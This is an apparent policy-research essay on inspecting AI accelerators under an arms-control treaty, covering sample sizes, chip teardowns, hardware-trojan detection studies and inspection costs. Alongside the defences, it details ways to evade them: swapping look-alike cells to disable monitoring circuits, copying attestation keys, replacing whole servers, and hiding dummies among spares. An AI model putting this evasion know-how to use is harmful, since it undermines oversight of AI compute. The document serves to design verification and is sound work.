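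The sample-size formula gives the share of counterfeits that a plan allowing no failures is likely to detect. A laboratory that opens three parts from a large lot has a 90 percent chance of finding a counterfeit only if about 54 percent of the lot is counterfeit. If it tests 45 parts, that share falls to about 5 percent. Small samples work for counterfeit chips because a fraudster who sells a reel of relabelled chips has little reason to mix in many genuine ones. They would work badly for a treaty inspector, who may be looking for a much smaller share. If an operator had replaced 130 of 100,000 accelerators, a sample of 45 would have about a 6 percent chance of including one of them.

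The standard orders its tests as a nested plan does and likewise reserves the destructive ones for a few parts. But it bases sample sizes on the size of the lot, not on how many items a cheat must falsify, so the costly sample is not calculated to catch what the cheap tests miss. Azarian describes a different measure of quality, counterfeit defect coverage. The committee lists 69 signs of counterfeiting, such as missing bond wires or wrong materials, and averages the confidence with which a set of tests would detect each relevant one. The target for the moderate tier is 65 percent. Coverage is closer to an identification probability than to a detection probability, since it does not depend on how many parts the laboratory draws.

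According to SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), test laboratories can also choose the set of tests that gives the best coverage within a limit on cost and time, except in the critical tier. The IAEA's optimized plans are similar.

When Azarian described the standard in 2022, its main gap for arms control was that it didn't cover tampered parts, which are chips that someone has deliberately altered to do something hidden. Such chips may pass all the usual manufacturing tests. A subgroup of the committee was working on a method to examine recovered netlists for unwanted behaviour.

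### Forty hidden changes in four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a laboratory can find such alterations. They used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer details. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had the original design files as well as the finished chips.

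The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files. It made ten changes to each design, in places it kept secret, so that the real chip would look tampered with. The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. According to the results the researchers presented, four changes per chip simulated an added cell where the design had only filler, and six simulated the replacement of one cell by another.

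A blue team then had to find the differences. It milled away the package, dissolved the silicon from the back with choline hydroxide, and photographed the bottom layer, which contains the cells. Software matched the pictures to the design file and compared each cell with a typical cell of the same label. It also checked filler cells for bright spots, which mark vertical connections that those cells should not have.

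| Process | Cells checked | Area (mm²) | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Checking every alarm at a minute each would take about nine hours, and the software needed another two to five hours per chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that dust and debris affected 161 cells, and that a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The team expected better results from a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips.

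The blue team missed three changes, all of them replaced cells on the newest chip, where it found only three of six. With six cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. The red team also chose its cells at random, which a real saboteur would not do.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples from the chip and recorded where the vertical connections usually lie. They then checked whether a suspect cell fitted another type better than the type on its label. This method found all 40 changes and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips.

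They also compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different things. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs had identical patterns of connections, and the method could not reliably tell the two cells in each of these pairs apart. Several of the most similar pairs are a cell and its logical opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Some pairs with the same pattern differ slightly in other structures, but it is unclear whether those differences would help identify a single cell in the pictures.

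To show the danger, they changed the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. They didn't manufacture the altered processors, and simply using one might reveal the fault, because programs would get access they should be refused. A few such swaps might also be enough for a cheat to defeat a monitoring circuit.

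Dorschel and colleagues note that other imaging techniques can reveal differences in doping, the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct, and might distinguish some of the pairs. Imaging a whole die that way would probably be expensive. Designers can instead avoid the ambiguous cells with little effect on area or speed, but this would help inspectors only with future chips, and only if the manufacturer cooperates.

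### From one square millimetre to 814

The largest of the four test areas was about two square millimetres. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours of microscope time for 0.96 square millimetres. If the time grew in proportion to area, an H100's processor die would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years on one microscope running day and night. The real time would be longer, because the H100 has much finer details. Ansari gives its transistor count as 80 billion, probably thousands of times as many as in the 28-nanometre test chip.

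The number of alarms would also grow. At the 28-nanometre rate, a laboratory would have about 300,000 to check, which would take some 5,000 hours at one minute each. Opening a second specimen would remove many of them, because dust seldom lands on the same cell in two specimens, while a change made in the factory would appear in both.

Published research has also fallen behind the industry. Among publications on opening chips that disclosed the manufacturing process studied, Karadağ and colleagues found only four on FinFET chips, which have upright, fin-shaped transistors and entered production around 2012. The H100 is a FinFET chip. None of the publications covered the type of transistor that followed around 2022. The team also tried to reproduce the main results behind 30 published sets of tools and data, and succeeded with seven. Commercial and government laboratories may be ahead of the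 published research. TechInsights has analysed the FinFET processor in a Huawei accelerator, but identifying its manufacturing process and main blocks takes far less work than checking every cell.

Inspectors could reduce the work by examining only the circuits that matter to the agreement. Ansari describes a proposed design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block checks a licence and can stop part of the chip from working. To run the chip freely, a cheat would presumably have to disable most of the blocks. If he had altered half of them, a laboratory that photographed four at random would have a 94 percent chance of including an altered one. Another design puts all the checks in a single guard processor, which the laboratory would have to examine completely, along with its connections. Neither design exists in working chips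 yet.

### How often a teardown recognises a false chip

The identification probabilities below are rough planning estimates, like those for the other two tests. In the second column, the laboratory also photographs the cells in one small region, such as the security circuits, and compares them with the design.

| False item | Package opened, die photographed and cut through | Cells of one region also compared with the design |
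|---|---|---|
| Older or different chip in a copied package | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Extra die hidden in the package | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A few cells in that region replaced at random | 0 | 0.5 |
| A few cells in that region replaced by look-alikes | 0 | 0 |
| Cells replaced elsewhere on the die | 0 | 0 |
| Altered firmware or a copied key | 0 | 0 |

The 0.5 is used because the blue team found three of the six replacements. The method of Dorschel and colleagues would raise it, but chips with finer details than the test chips would probably lower it again. An inspectorate could replace this guess with a measurement by using the red team's trick of secretly changing a few labels in the design file it gives its laboratory, then counting how many the laboratory reports.

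The 0 for look-alike cells assumes pictures and software no better than those in the reanalysis. Opening more accelerators then does not help, because the laboratory would miss the same change in each one. It does not help with firmware either, which leaves no visible trace in the silicon, so inspectors have to rely on attestation to check it.

Teardown works best against a change made during manufacture. A factory prints all the chips of one design from a set of masks, which carry the pattern of each layer. If someone alters a mask, every chip printed with it has the change, so inspectors need to open only a few chips per production batch. They would have to open more to catch someone altering finished chips one by one, but changing a finished chip's circuit is much harder than changing its label or package.

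### Design files and trusted specimens

The laboratory has to know what the chip should look like to recognise an alteration. Curtiss-Wright's *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), the test procedure of an American defence supplier, warns that its methods may not distinguish authentic parts from counterfeits without known authentic examples or the manufacturer's help. PJLA's AS6171 checklist lets a laboratory compare a part with an authentic specimen or with published specifications. A laboratory with neither may check whether the parts in the lot are consistent with each other.

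Comparing the sampled chips with one another would reveal a few substitutes in an operator's racks, but not an altered mask, which would change all the chips in the same way. To detect an altered mask, inspectors need either the design file or a chip that they trust more than the one they are checking. A chip that they collected at the factory might come from the altered mask too. Chips made before the agreement would be better references, since nobody then had a reason to evade its rules, but every later revision of the chip would need a new reference.

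The design file of a leading accelerator is among its maker's most valuable secrets, and a rival state would want to see it. Puschner and colleagues offer a partial solution. They published only reduced design files, which contain the outlines of the cells but omit the full circuit layout, according to the description of their data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The comparison needs only the bottom layer of the chip, so a laboratory could do it without photographing the wiring, but it would then miss any change made only to the wires.

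Secrecy is harder to defend for the physical chip, because anyone who can buy an accelerator can have it opened, and TechInsights has already opened Huawei's. The case for secrecy is stronger for chips that a company makes only for its own data centers, because rivals can't buy them. It is also uncertain whether a laboratory can legally share what it finds. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers rarely publish microscope images of real chips, often because of legal limits and intellectual property claims.

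Modern packages such as the H100's hold a processor die and several stacks of memory dies side by side. In a stack, each die hides the one below it, so the laboratory has to grind through them one at a time or cut the stack in two and examine the cross-section. A cross-section shows the number of dies and helps identify their maker, and the powered test has already measured how much memory works. A thorough search of every memory die for altered circuits would multiply the work, and a change in how the processor obeys a limit is less likely to be hidden there.

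### From the rack to the laboratory

The inspected state could defeat a teardown by making sure that the laboratory opens the wrong chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which deals with protected areas inside processors, recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" procedure. The supplier presents all its chips before the verifier chooses which ones to destroy, so the supplier can't prepare good specimens just for the laboratory. Inspectors apply the same principle when they draw samples from the declared inventory after they arrive.

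The chip then has to reach the laboratory unchanged. The inspector can watch the operator remove it, put it in a container that both sides seal, and accompany it. IAEA inspectors ship their samples to a central laboratory in a similar way. Unlike a can of uranium powder, an accelerator that supports attestation has its own signing key, so the inspector can check its signature at the site and the laboratory can check it again before opening the chip's package. If a genuine chip replaced an altered one on the way, the second signature will come from a different key, unless the cheat copied the first key into the substitute.

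The operator has less to fear from sending a chip to the laboratory than from a powered test that runs the inspector's software. The accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip doesn't carry a trained model out of the building. The operator does lose the chip, and would want a replacement or payment.

Choosing the laboratory may be the hardest part. AS6171 requires laboratories to be accredited, but accreditation covers their competence, not their neutrality between two rival states. Each side could instead open chips from the same random draw in its own laboratory, with observers from the other. If only one laboratory reported an altered circuit, they could exchange images of the disputed region and open another specimen from the same batch. This would settle disputes over altered masks, since any chip from the batch would show the change, but not a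 dispute over a single altered chip, because the laboratory that found the alteration would have destroyed the evidence.

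## An inspection plan for 100,000 accelerators

The inspection plan in this section is for an imaginary data center whose operator declares 100,000 accelerators, eight in each of 12,500 servers. The plan is also an illustration, and no inspectorate or treaty draft has proposed it.

The goal quantity is 1,000 accelerators' worth of hidden computing capacity, and inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of missing it, so β is 0.1. This goal makes sense because a hidden site with 1,000 accelerators is hard to see from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts, so inspectors would have to notice the loss at the site the chips came from.

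If the cheat removes 1,000 accelerators and leaves gaps or non-working dummies, the sample-size formula gives

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = 229.99

so inspectors check 230. How they should divide those checks among the tests depends on what the cheat leaves in the racks.

### Substitutes that run a little slower

A careful cheat leaves working chips. Suppose he replaces genuine accelerators with weaker ones that report the right name and serial number, and a powered test can't reveal a shortfall in speed of less than 20 percent. That threshold lies between the 9 and 25 percent that follow from two published measurements of how much identical accelerators differ. The cheat then gains at most 0.2 of an accelerator from each swap, so he has to make 5,000 swaps to reach his goal. A teardown recognises a different chip almost every time. The formula gives

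n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5,000)) = 46.04

or 47 teardowns.

The rest of the plan follows the three-step rule from the spent-fuel pond. Teardowns and powered tests together have to guard against a cheat who takes whole accelerators and needs only 1,000 of them. That takes 230 checks, of which 183 can be powered tests. Inspectors don't need to sight a separate sample, because the 230 checks would also find gaps and dummies.

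A better powered test saves teardowns almost in proportion:

| Smallest shortfall the powered test recognises | Swaps the cheat needs | Teardowns | Powered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4,000 | 58 | 172 |
| 20 percent | 5,000 | 47 | 183 |
| 9.1 percent | 10,990 | 21 | 209 |
| 5 percent | 20,000 | 12 | 218 |

The IAEA manual has a closer approximation for cases in which samples are costly and the falsified items make up a sizeable share of the stratum:

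n = ½ (1 − β^(1/r)) (2N − r + 1)

For 5,000 swaps it gives 45 teardowns instead of 47. Saving two accelerators is worth the extra arithmetic, but the calculations below use the simpler formula.

### What the substitutes are worth to the cheat

The figure of 47 assumes that the cheat could otherwise run the substitutes at the hidden site. Because they run at 80 percent of an accelerator's speed, each swap then gains him only 0.2 of an accelerator. If he has no other use for the substitutes, each swap gains him a whole accelerator, so he needs only 1,000 swaps. The powered tests miss all of them, and inspectors need 230 teardowns.

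The assumption is hard to defend for a cheat who has many substitute chips. Five thousand chips at 80 percent speed are equivalent to 4,000 accelerators, four times the goal quantity. Someone with that much unregistered capacity has little reason to smuggle it into a declared site.

The number of teardowns needed probably lies in between. A hidden site has to stay small to escape notice, and a cheat who can power only 1,000 accelerators there has less use for slower substitutes. If a substitute is worth half its speed to him, each swap gains him the equivalent of 0.6 of an accelerator, so he needs 1,667 swaps and inspectors need 139 teardowns. A planner who can't estimate what the substitutes are worth to him should plan for 230 teardowns.

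Suitable substitutes may also be scarce. An A100 runs 42 percent slower than an H100 and would fail the powered test. The cheat would need a chip with a speed between the two, perhaps another manufacturer's model or factory rejects with some circuits switched off. To pass attestation, he would also have to copy the secret key out of every accelerator he removed.

### Alterations that leave the speed unchanged

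A cheat can leave genuine chips in the racks and alter them, which saves him from having to find substitutes. Suppose the agreement requires each accelerator to contain a circuit that records or limits its use, and the cheat disables that circuit. The accelerator still has the right serial number and runs at full speed, but he can now use it for forbidden training. Each altered accelerator gives him its full capacity to use in secret, so he has to alter only 1,000. Inspectors can't detect the change by sighting the accelerators or measuring their speed, so they need 230 teardowns.

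This is why the saving seen in nuclear inspections disappears for altered chips. The uranium plant needed few accurate measurements because a good quick test forced a thief to take only a small fraction, f, from each of many items. But the gain from altering a chip doesn't depend on the size of the trace left behind. A cheat who changes a few cells among millions still gets the use of the whole chip, so f stays at 1. Lowering the powered test's threshold from 20 percent to 5 percent therefore removes 35 of the teardowns needed to detect slower substitutes, but none of those needed to detect altered circuits.

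A plan designed only to catch slower substitutes would do badly against a cheat who alters 1,000 circuits. Its 47 teardowns would have a 37.5 percent chance of catching the cheat, and 12 teardowns would have an 11 percent chance.

*TPAD* (2015), a chip security paper, considers a batch of 100,000 chips of which 50 contain a hidden malicious circuit. It estimates that a laboratory would have to destroy about 8 percent of the batch to have a 99 percent chance of finding one. The sample-size formula gives a slightly higher figure of 8,799 chips, or 8.8 percent. If only one chip contained the circuit, the laboratory would have to destroy 99 percent of the batch for the same chance. The paper concludes that buyers need nondestructive tests when an attacker alters few chips.

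According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), screening that is fast enough for large numbers of parts gives limited protection against changes that preserve normal behaviour. Laboratories therefore apply conclusive methods to small samples, risky lots and parts that already look suspicious.

Tamper-evident packages would help inspectors detect alterations made to chips after manufacture. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could easily confirm that nobody had modified chips with such packages. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from later inspection. An inspector could then examine a sampled accelerator's package and put the accelerator back. But this check would miss a circuit altered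 at the factory, because the package would be undamaged.

A small production run would be enough to make 1,000 altered chips at the factory. Fewer than 90 dies the size of the H100's fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so about 20 wafers would be enough even if many dies failed. If inspectors knew which batch each accelerator came from, they could open one from every batch and be sure of finding a batch that was altered throughout. With 1,500 accelerators to a batch, that would take 67 teardowns instead of 230. However, the factory supplies the batch records, and a factory that makes altered chips for a state can also falsify them.

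A teardown misses altered firmware, which a cheaper test can reveal, whereas the pond's tomograph misses nothing that the cheaper tests can reveal. Inspectors should therefore run a powered test, including attestation, on each of the 230 accelerators before sending it to the laboratory, using the same sample for both tests.

### How sensitive the sample is

The totals below apply to powered tests and teardowns together if the cheat uses slower substitutes, and to teardowns alone if he alters circuits.

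| Change to the plan | Accelerators to check |
|---|---|
| None (goal of 1,000, 90 percent detection) | 230 |
| Goal of 5,000 accelerators | 47 |
| Goal of 100 accelerators | 2,277 |
| 50 percent detection | 70 |
| 95 percent detection | 300 |
| Test recognises 90 percent of falsified accelerators | 256 |
| Test recognises 50 percent of falsified accelerators | 460 |

The goal quantity matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that authorities could keep control of declared chips even if a violation required less computing, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. They accept that enforcement would cost more. The increase can be steep under a plan that relies on samples. With a goal quantity of 100, inspectors looking for altered circuits would destroy 2.3 percent of the site's accelerators.

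The last two rows assume that the test's mistakes are independent, as they might be if a laboratory's images vary in quality. These rows don't apply to look-alike cells, which the laboratory would miss every time.

Shavit reached similar numbers for a different kind of evidence. He calculated how many chips inspectors must examine to find one that had saved a snapshot of its memory during a forbidden training run. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a run of about 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 314 of them for a year, his answer was 771 chips a year. The sample-size formula gives 731 for 314 falsified items. Shavit's figure is higher because he assumes that a chip saves a snapshot at random about every ten days, which leaves a 5 percent chance that it has saved none in the past month. Dividing 731 by 0.95 to account for this gives 769.

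### Choosing accelerators instead of servers

Because a powered test can run on all eight accelerators in a server at once, inspectors might be tempted to test 29 whole servers, which hold 232 accelerators. A cheat who expected this would replace whole servers. He needs only 125 of them, and the chance that all 125 escape the sample is

(1 − 29/12,500)^125 = 0.75

The inspectors would catch him only about 25 percent of the time, though they had tested as many accelerators as the plan requires.

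If the inspectors draw one accelerator from each of 230 servers, they have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the cheat, whether he replaces 125 whole servers or one accelerator in each of 1,000 servers. In a fully random draw of 230 accelerators, about two pairs would share a server, and the inspectors can redraw the second accelerator of each pair.

Running the powered tests on the other seven accelerators in each chosen server takes hardly any extra time and makes scattered substitutes almost impossible to miss. Inspectors still have to visit as many servers, because a cheat who replaces whole servers would have substitutes in only 125 of them. For teardowns, inspectors open only one accelerator per server, because each teardown is expensive.

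The draw must be random. The IAEA manual warns inspectors not to choose items because they are easy to reach, since a thief would then falsify the others, and not to trust their own ability to pick at random. It suggests numbering all the items and using random numbers. One of the IAEA's computer programs then tells the inspector how many items to skip before the next one to test. In a hall with 12,500 servers, inspectors would pass about 54 between stops. Each side could supply part of the number that starts the random sequence, so that neither could control the draw.

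*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing for such inspections. Inspectors would name the chips by their identifiers, and the operator would have to give access to those chips.

Avellar suggests a cheaper routine for exported chips. Authorities would name random serial numbers, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This helps show that chips have not left the country, but it is weaker against a hidden site in the same country, because the owner could fetch a chip from there within a day. Inspectors in the data center can give the owner only minutes to produce the chip.

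### What the plan costs

Let S be the number of servers sighted, P the number of powered tests and T the number of teardowns, with unit costs a, b and c. The inspection costs

C = aS + bP + cT

The unit costs are mostly assumptions. Reading a server's label takes about a minute, which costs $2.50 if an inspector's time costs $150 an hour including travel. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about two hours per chip, so a powered test costs $300 at the same rate. Moving a server's accelerators into the inspector's own test machine also takes roughly two hours.

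A teardown destroys an accelerator worth about $31,000. Opening the package and photographing the die to identify the chip might cost another $10,000. Comparing the cells in one small region with the design might cost $50,000, for 100 hours of microscope time at $500 an hour. At the speed researchers achieved on a 28-nanometre chip, 100 hours would cover less than 3 square millimetres. Imaging the whole die would take about 30,000 hours and cost $15 million.

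| Plan | Powered tests | Teardowns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower substitutes, 20 percent threshold | 183 | 47 | $2.0 million |
| Slower substitutes, 5 percent threshold | 218 | 12 | $0.6 million |
| Altered circuits, one small region examined | 230 | 230 | $18.7 million |
| Altered circuits, one small region, goal of 100 | 2,277 | 2,277 | $185 million |
| Altered circuits, whole die examined | 230 | 230 | $3.5 billion |

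Each total includes $31,250 for reading the labels on all 12,500 servers.

In the plan with a 20 percent threshold, teardowns account for 96 percent of the cost. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point saves about 2.3 teardowns, or $94,000. Lowering it from 20 percent to 5 would justify spending up to about $6,500 more on every powered test, for example on better cooling or a longer run.

Examining whole dies would cost more than the site's accelerators, which are worth $3.1 billion, and would take one microscope almost 800 years. A search for altered circuits is practical only if the circuits that matter to the agreement are in a small region that inspectors know in advance.

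Labour is a smaller problem. With 183 powered tests and a full round of labels, inspectors would work about 574 hours, or 12 working days for a team of six. They could also spread the teardowns over the year by opening 58 accelerators each quarter. If 1,000 circuits had been altered, they would have a 44 percent chance of finding at least one in a single visit and a 90 percent chance over four visits, but they might not find one until the end of the year.

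### Sighting every accelerator anyway

Inspectors should sight the whole inventory, although sighting only a sample adds nothing to the plan. They can read the labels on all the servers in about 208 hours and collect the serial numbers of all 100,000 accelerators by software. The IAEA manual lists counting items and reconciling records among the activities that inspectors may carry out in full while sampling everything else.

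An inspector who walks past every rack will also see any servers the operator has left off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, verifying a plant's design, to make sure a data center has no hidden rooms where undeclared accelerators could run. In a building with 100,000 accelerators, the power used by 1,000 more in a hidden room would be easy to overlook.

The count can also detect losses far below the goal quantity. If the operator has removed ten servers and left gaps, a sample of 230 servers has a 17 percent chance of including at least one gap, while checking every label would almost certainly reveal the gaps. To evade the count, the operator would have to replace every server he takes with a convincing dummy.

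Finally, complete lists of serial numbers reveal duplicates. Suppose the operator sells 1,000 accelerators, leaves dummies with copied serial numbers in their place, and the buyers register the genuine ones at another site. If inspectors sample 230 of 100,000 accelerators at each site, the chance that any copied number turns up in both samples is about half a percent. Comparing full lists from the two sites would reveal all 1,000 duplicates.

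The list should also include spare accelerators. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures on a large American research system, projects that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with faulty GPUs. At this site that would mean 5,000 to 20,000 spares, many times the goal quantity. Dummies are easy to hide among switched-off spares in a storeroom, so inspectors should test the same share of spares as of accelerators in use.

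### Seals between visits

Seals can make later visits much cheaper. Suppose inspectors seal every server at the end of the first inspection, which would take about 417 hours at two minutes each. By the next visit, technicians have opened 1,250 servers for repairs and logged each opening. Those servers hold 10,000 accelerators, and if the other seals are intact, nobody has changed any accelerators except those. The cheat still has to falsify 1,000 accelerators to reach his goal, so the formula now gives

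n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = 23.0

or 23 checks instead of 230. Against slower substitutes, 5 would be teardowns and 18 powered tests. Inspectors would also examine the seals on 206 of the 11,250 unopened servers, in case the cheat had broken into 125 of them. With a full round of labels, the visit would cost about $240,000 instead of $2 million.

The seals would also protect any falsification that the first inspection missed, and the first inspection has a 10 percent chance of missing 1,000 altered accelerators. Inspectors should therefore keep taking part of each sample from the sealed servers.

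A cheater might open a seal without leaving a trace, so inspectors need cameras as well. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors would check when they visit. They note that data centers already have security cameras, so operators are used to being filmed.

### After one falsified accelerator turns up

The plan allows no failures in the sample. In the IAEA manual, a single defect counts as detection, because this rule keeps the sample as small as possible. The IAEA expected that inspectors would usually respond by estimating the defect's effect on the material balance, though the manual also mentions checking the whole stratum.

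Chips call for a stronger response, because one confirmed fake in a sample this small is unlikely to be the only one at the site. If the site had a single falsified accelerator, a sample of 230 would include it in only 1 of every 435 inspections. If inspectors find exactly one, the best estimate is that 435 of the 100,000 accelerators are falsified, but the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,700. The inspectors can't yet tell whether the operator has reached the goal quantity.

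Inspectors who find a fake should widen the search before the operator can put genuine chips back. They can seal the server that held the fake and test its other seven accelerators, then the rest of the rack and everything from the same delivery, since a cheater probably bought or built the fakes together. Next, if the fake is a slower substitute or a dummy, they can cut the site's outside connections and run a ten-minute powered test on all 100,000 accelerators at once. At H200 rental prices, the lost service would cost $36,000 to $100,000, less than the cost of three teardowns.

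A search for altered circuits can't work that way, because the altered accelerators would pass the powered test. But once the laboratory knows what the alteration looks like, it may find a sign that is cheaper to test for, such as a slightly different power draw. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* mentions that some laboratories already analyse such indirect signals when they suspect a part. If inspectors find no such sign, they have to open more accelerators, starting with the production batch of the first altered one. To be 90 percent sure of finding another if at least 100 altered accelerators remain, they would need to open about 2,277.

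The operator might have innocently bought 50 relabelled chips from a dishonest supplier, and a sample of 230 would include at least one of them 11 percent of the time. The operator could support this explanation with invoices, and inspectors could check whether the other false accelerators came from the same supplier. They would still count a chip as missing for each false accelerator until somebody found the genuine one.

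Inspectors may find nothing false even when the operator is dishonest. The IAEA manual gives an upper limit on how many defects may remain after a clean inspection. After 230 clean teardowns, inspectors can be 90 percent confident that the site has no more than 995 accelerators with alterations of the kinds a teardown can detect. After 47 clean ones, the limit is 4,780.

### Faulty accelerators at an honest site

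A rule that allows no failures will often lead inspectors to accuse an honest operator if they count ordinary breakdowns as defects. Avellar cites *Story of Two GPUs*, in which staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 accelerators a year. At the same rate, technicians at this site would replace about 450 a year. If the operator never updated the register, a sample of 230 taken after a year would have a 65 percent chance of containing at least one unlisted serial number.

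The operator therefore has to report both serial numbers for each replacement and keep the failed accelerator until inspectors have seen it. A mismatch in the log isn't a defect if the old accelerator is in the storeroom. An operator who reported 1,500 failures in a year, more than three times the expected number, would also have to explain why.

Failed accelerators can't replace the random sample as the laboratory's source of chips, even if they are free, because the operator decides which accelerators to report as broken, and a cheat would never report an altered one.

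Inspectors will also find dead accelerators during powered tests. If technicians take a month on average to replace one, about 38 will be out of service at any time. Inspectors who test all eight accelerators in each of 183 servers would then find a dead one on about two visits in five. They can try it in their own test server and, if it still doesn't work, send it to the laboratory, where a photograph of the die would show whether it is the declared model. The laboratory examination costs only about $10,000, because the accelerator is already worthless.

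Slow accelerators will cause some false alarms too. With the alarm limit at four standard deviations, about three of the site's 100,000 genuine accelerators would fall below it by chance. If inspectors tested 183 servers per visit, about one visit in 20 would produce a false alarm. Poor cooling would cause more. A shortfall in memory is more suspicious than a slow result. *Story of Two GPUs* found that GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU's hardware, so a genuine accelerator seldom fails a memory test.
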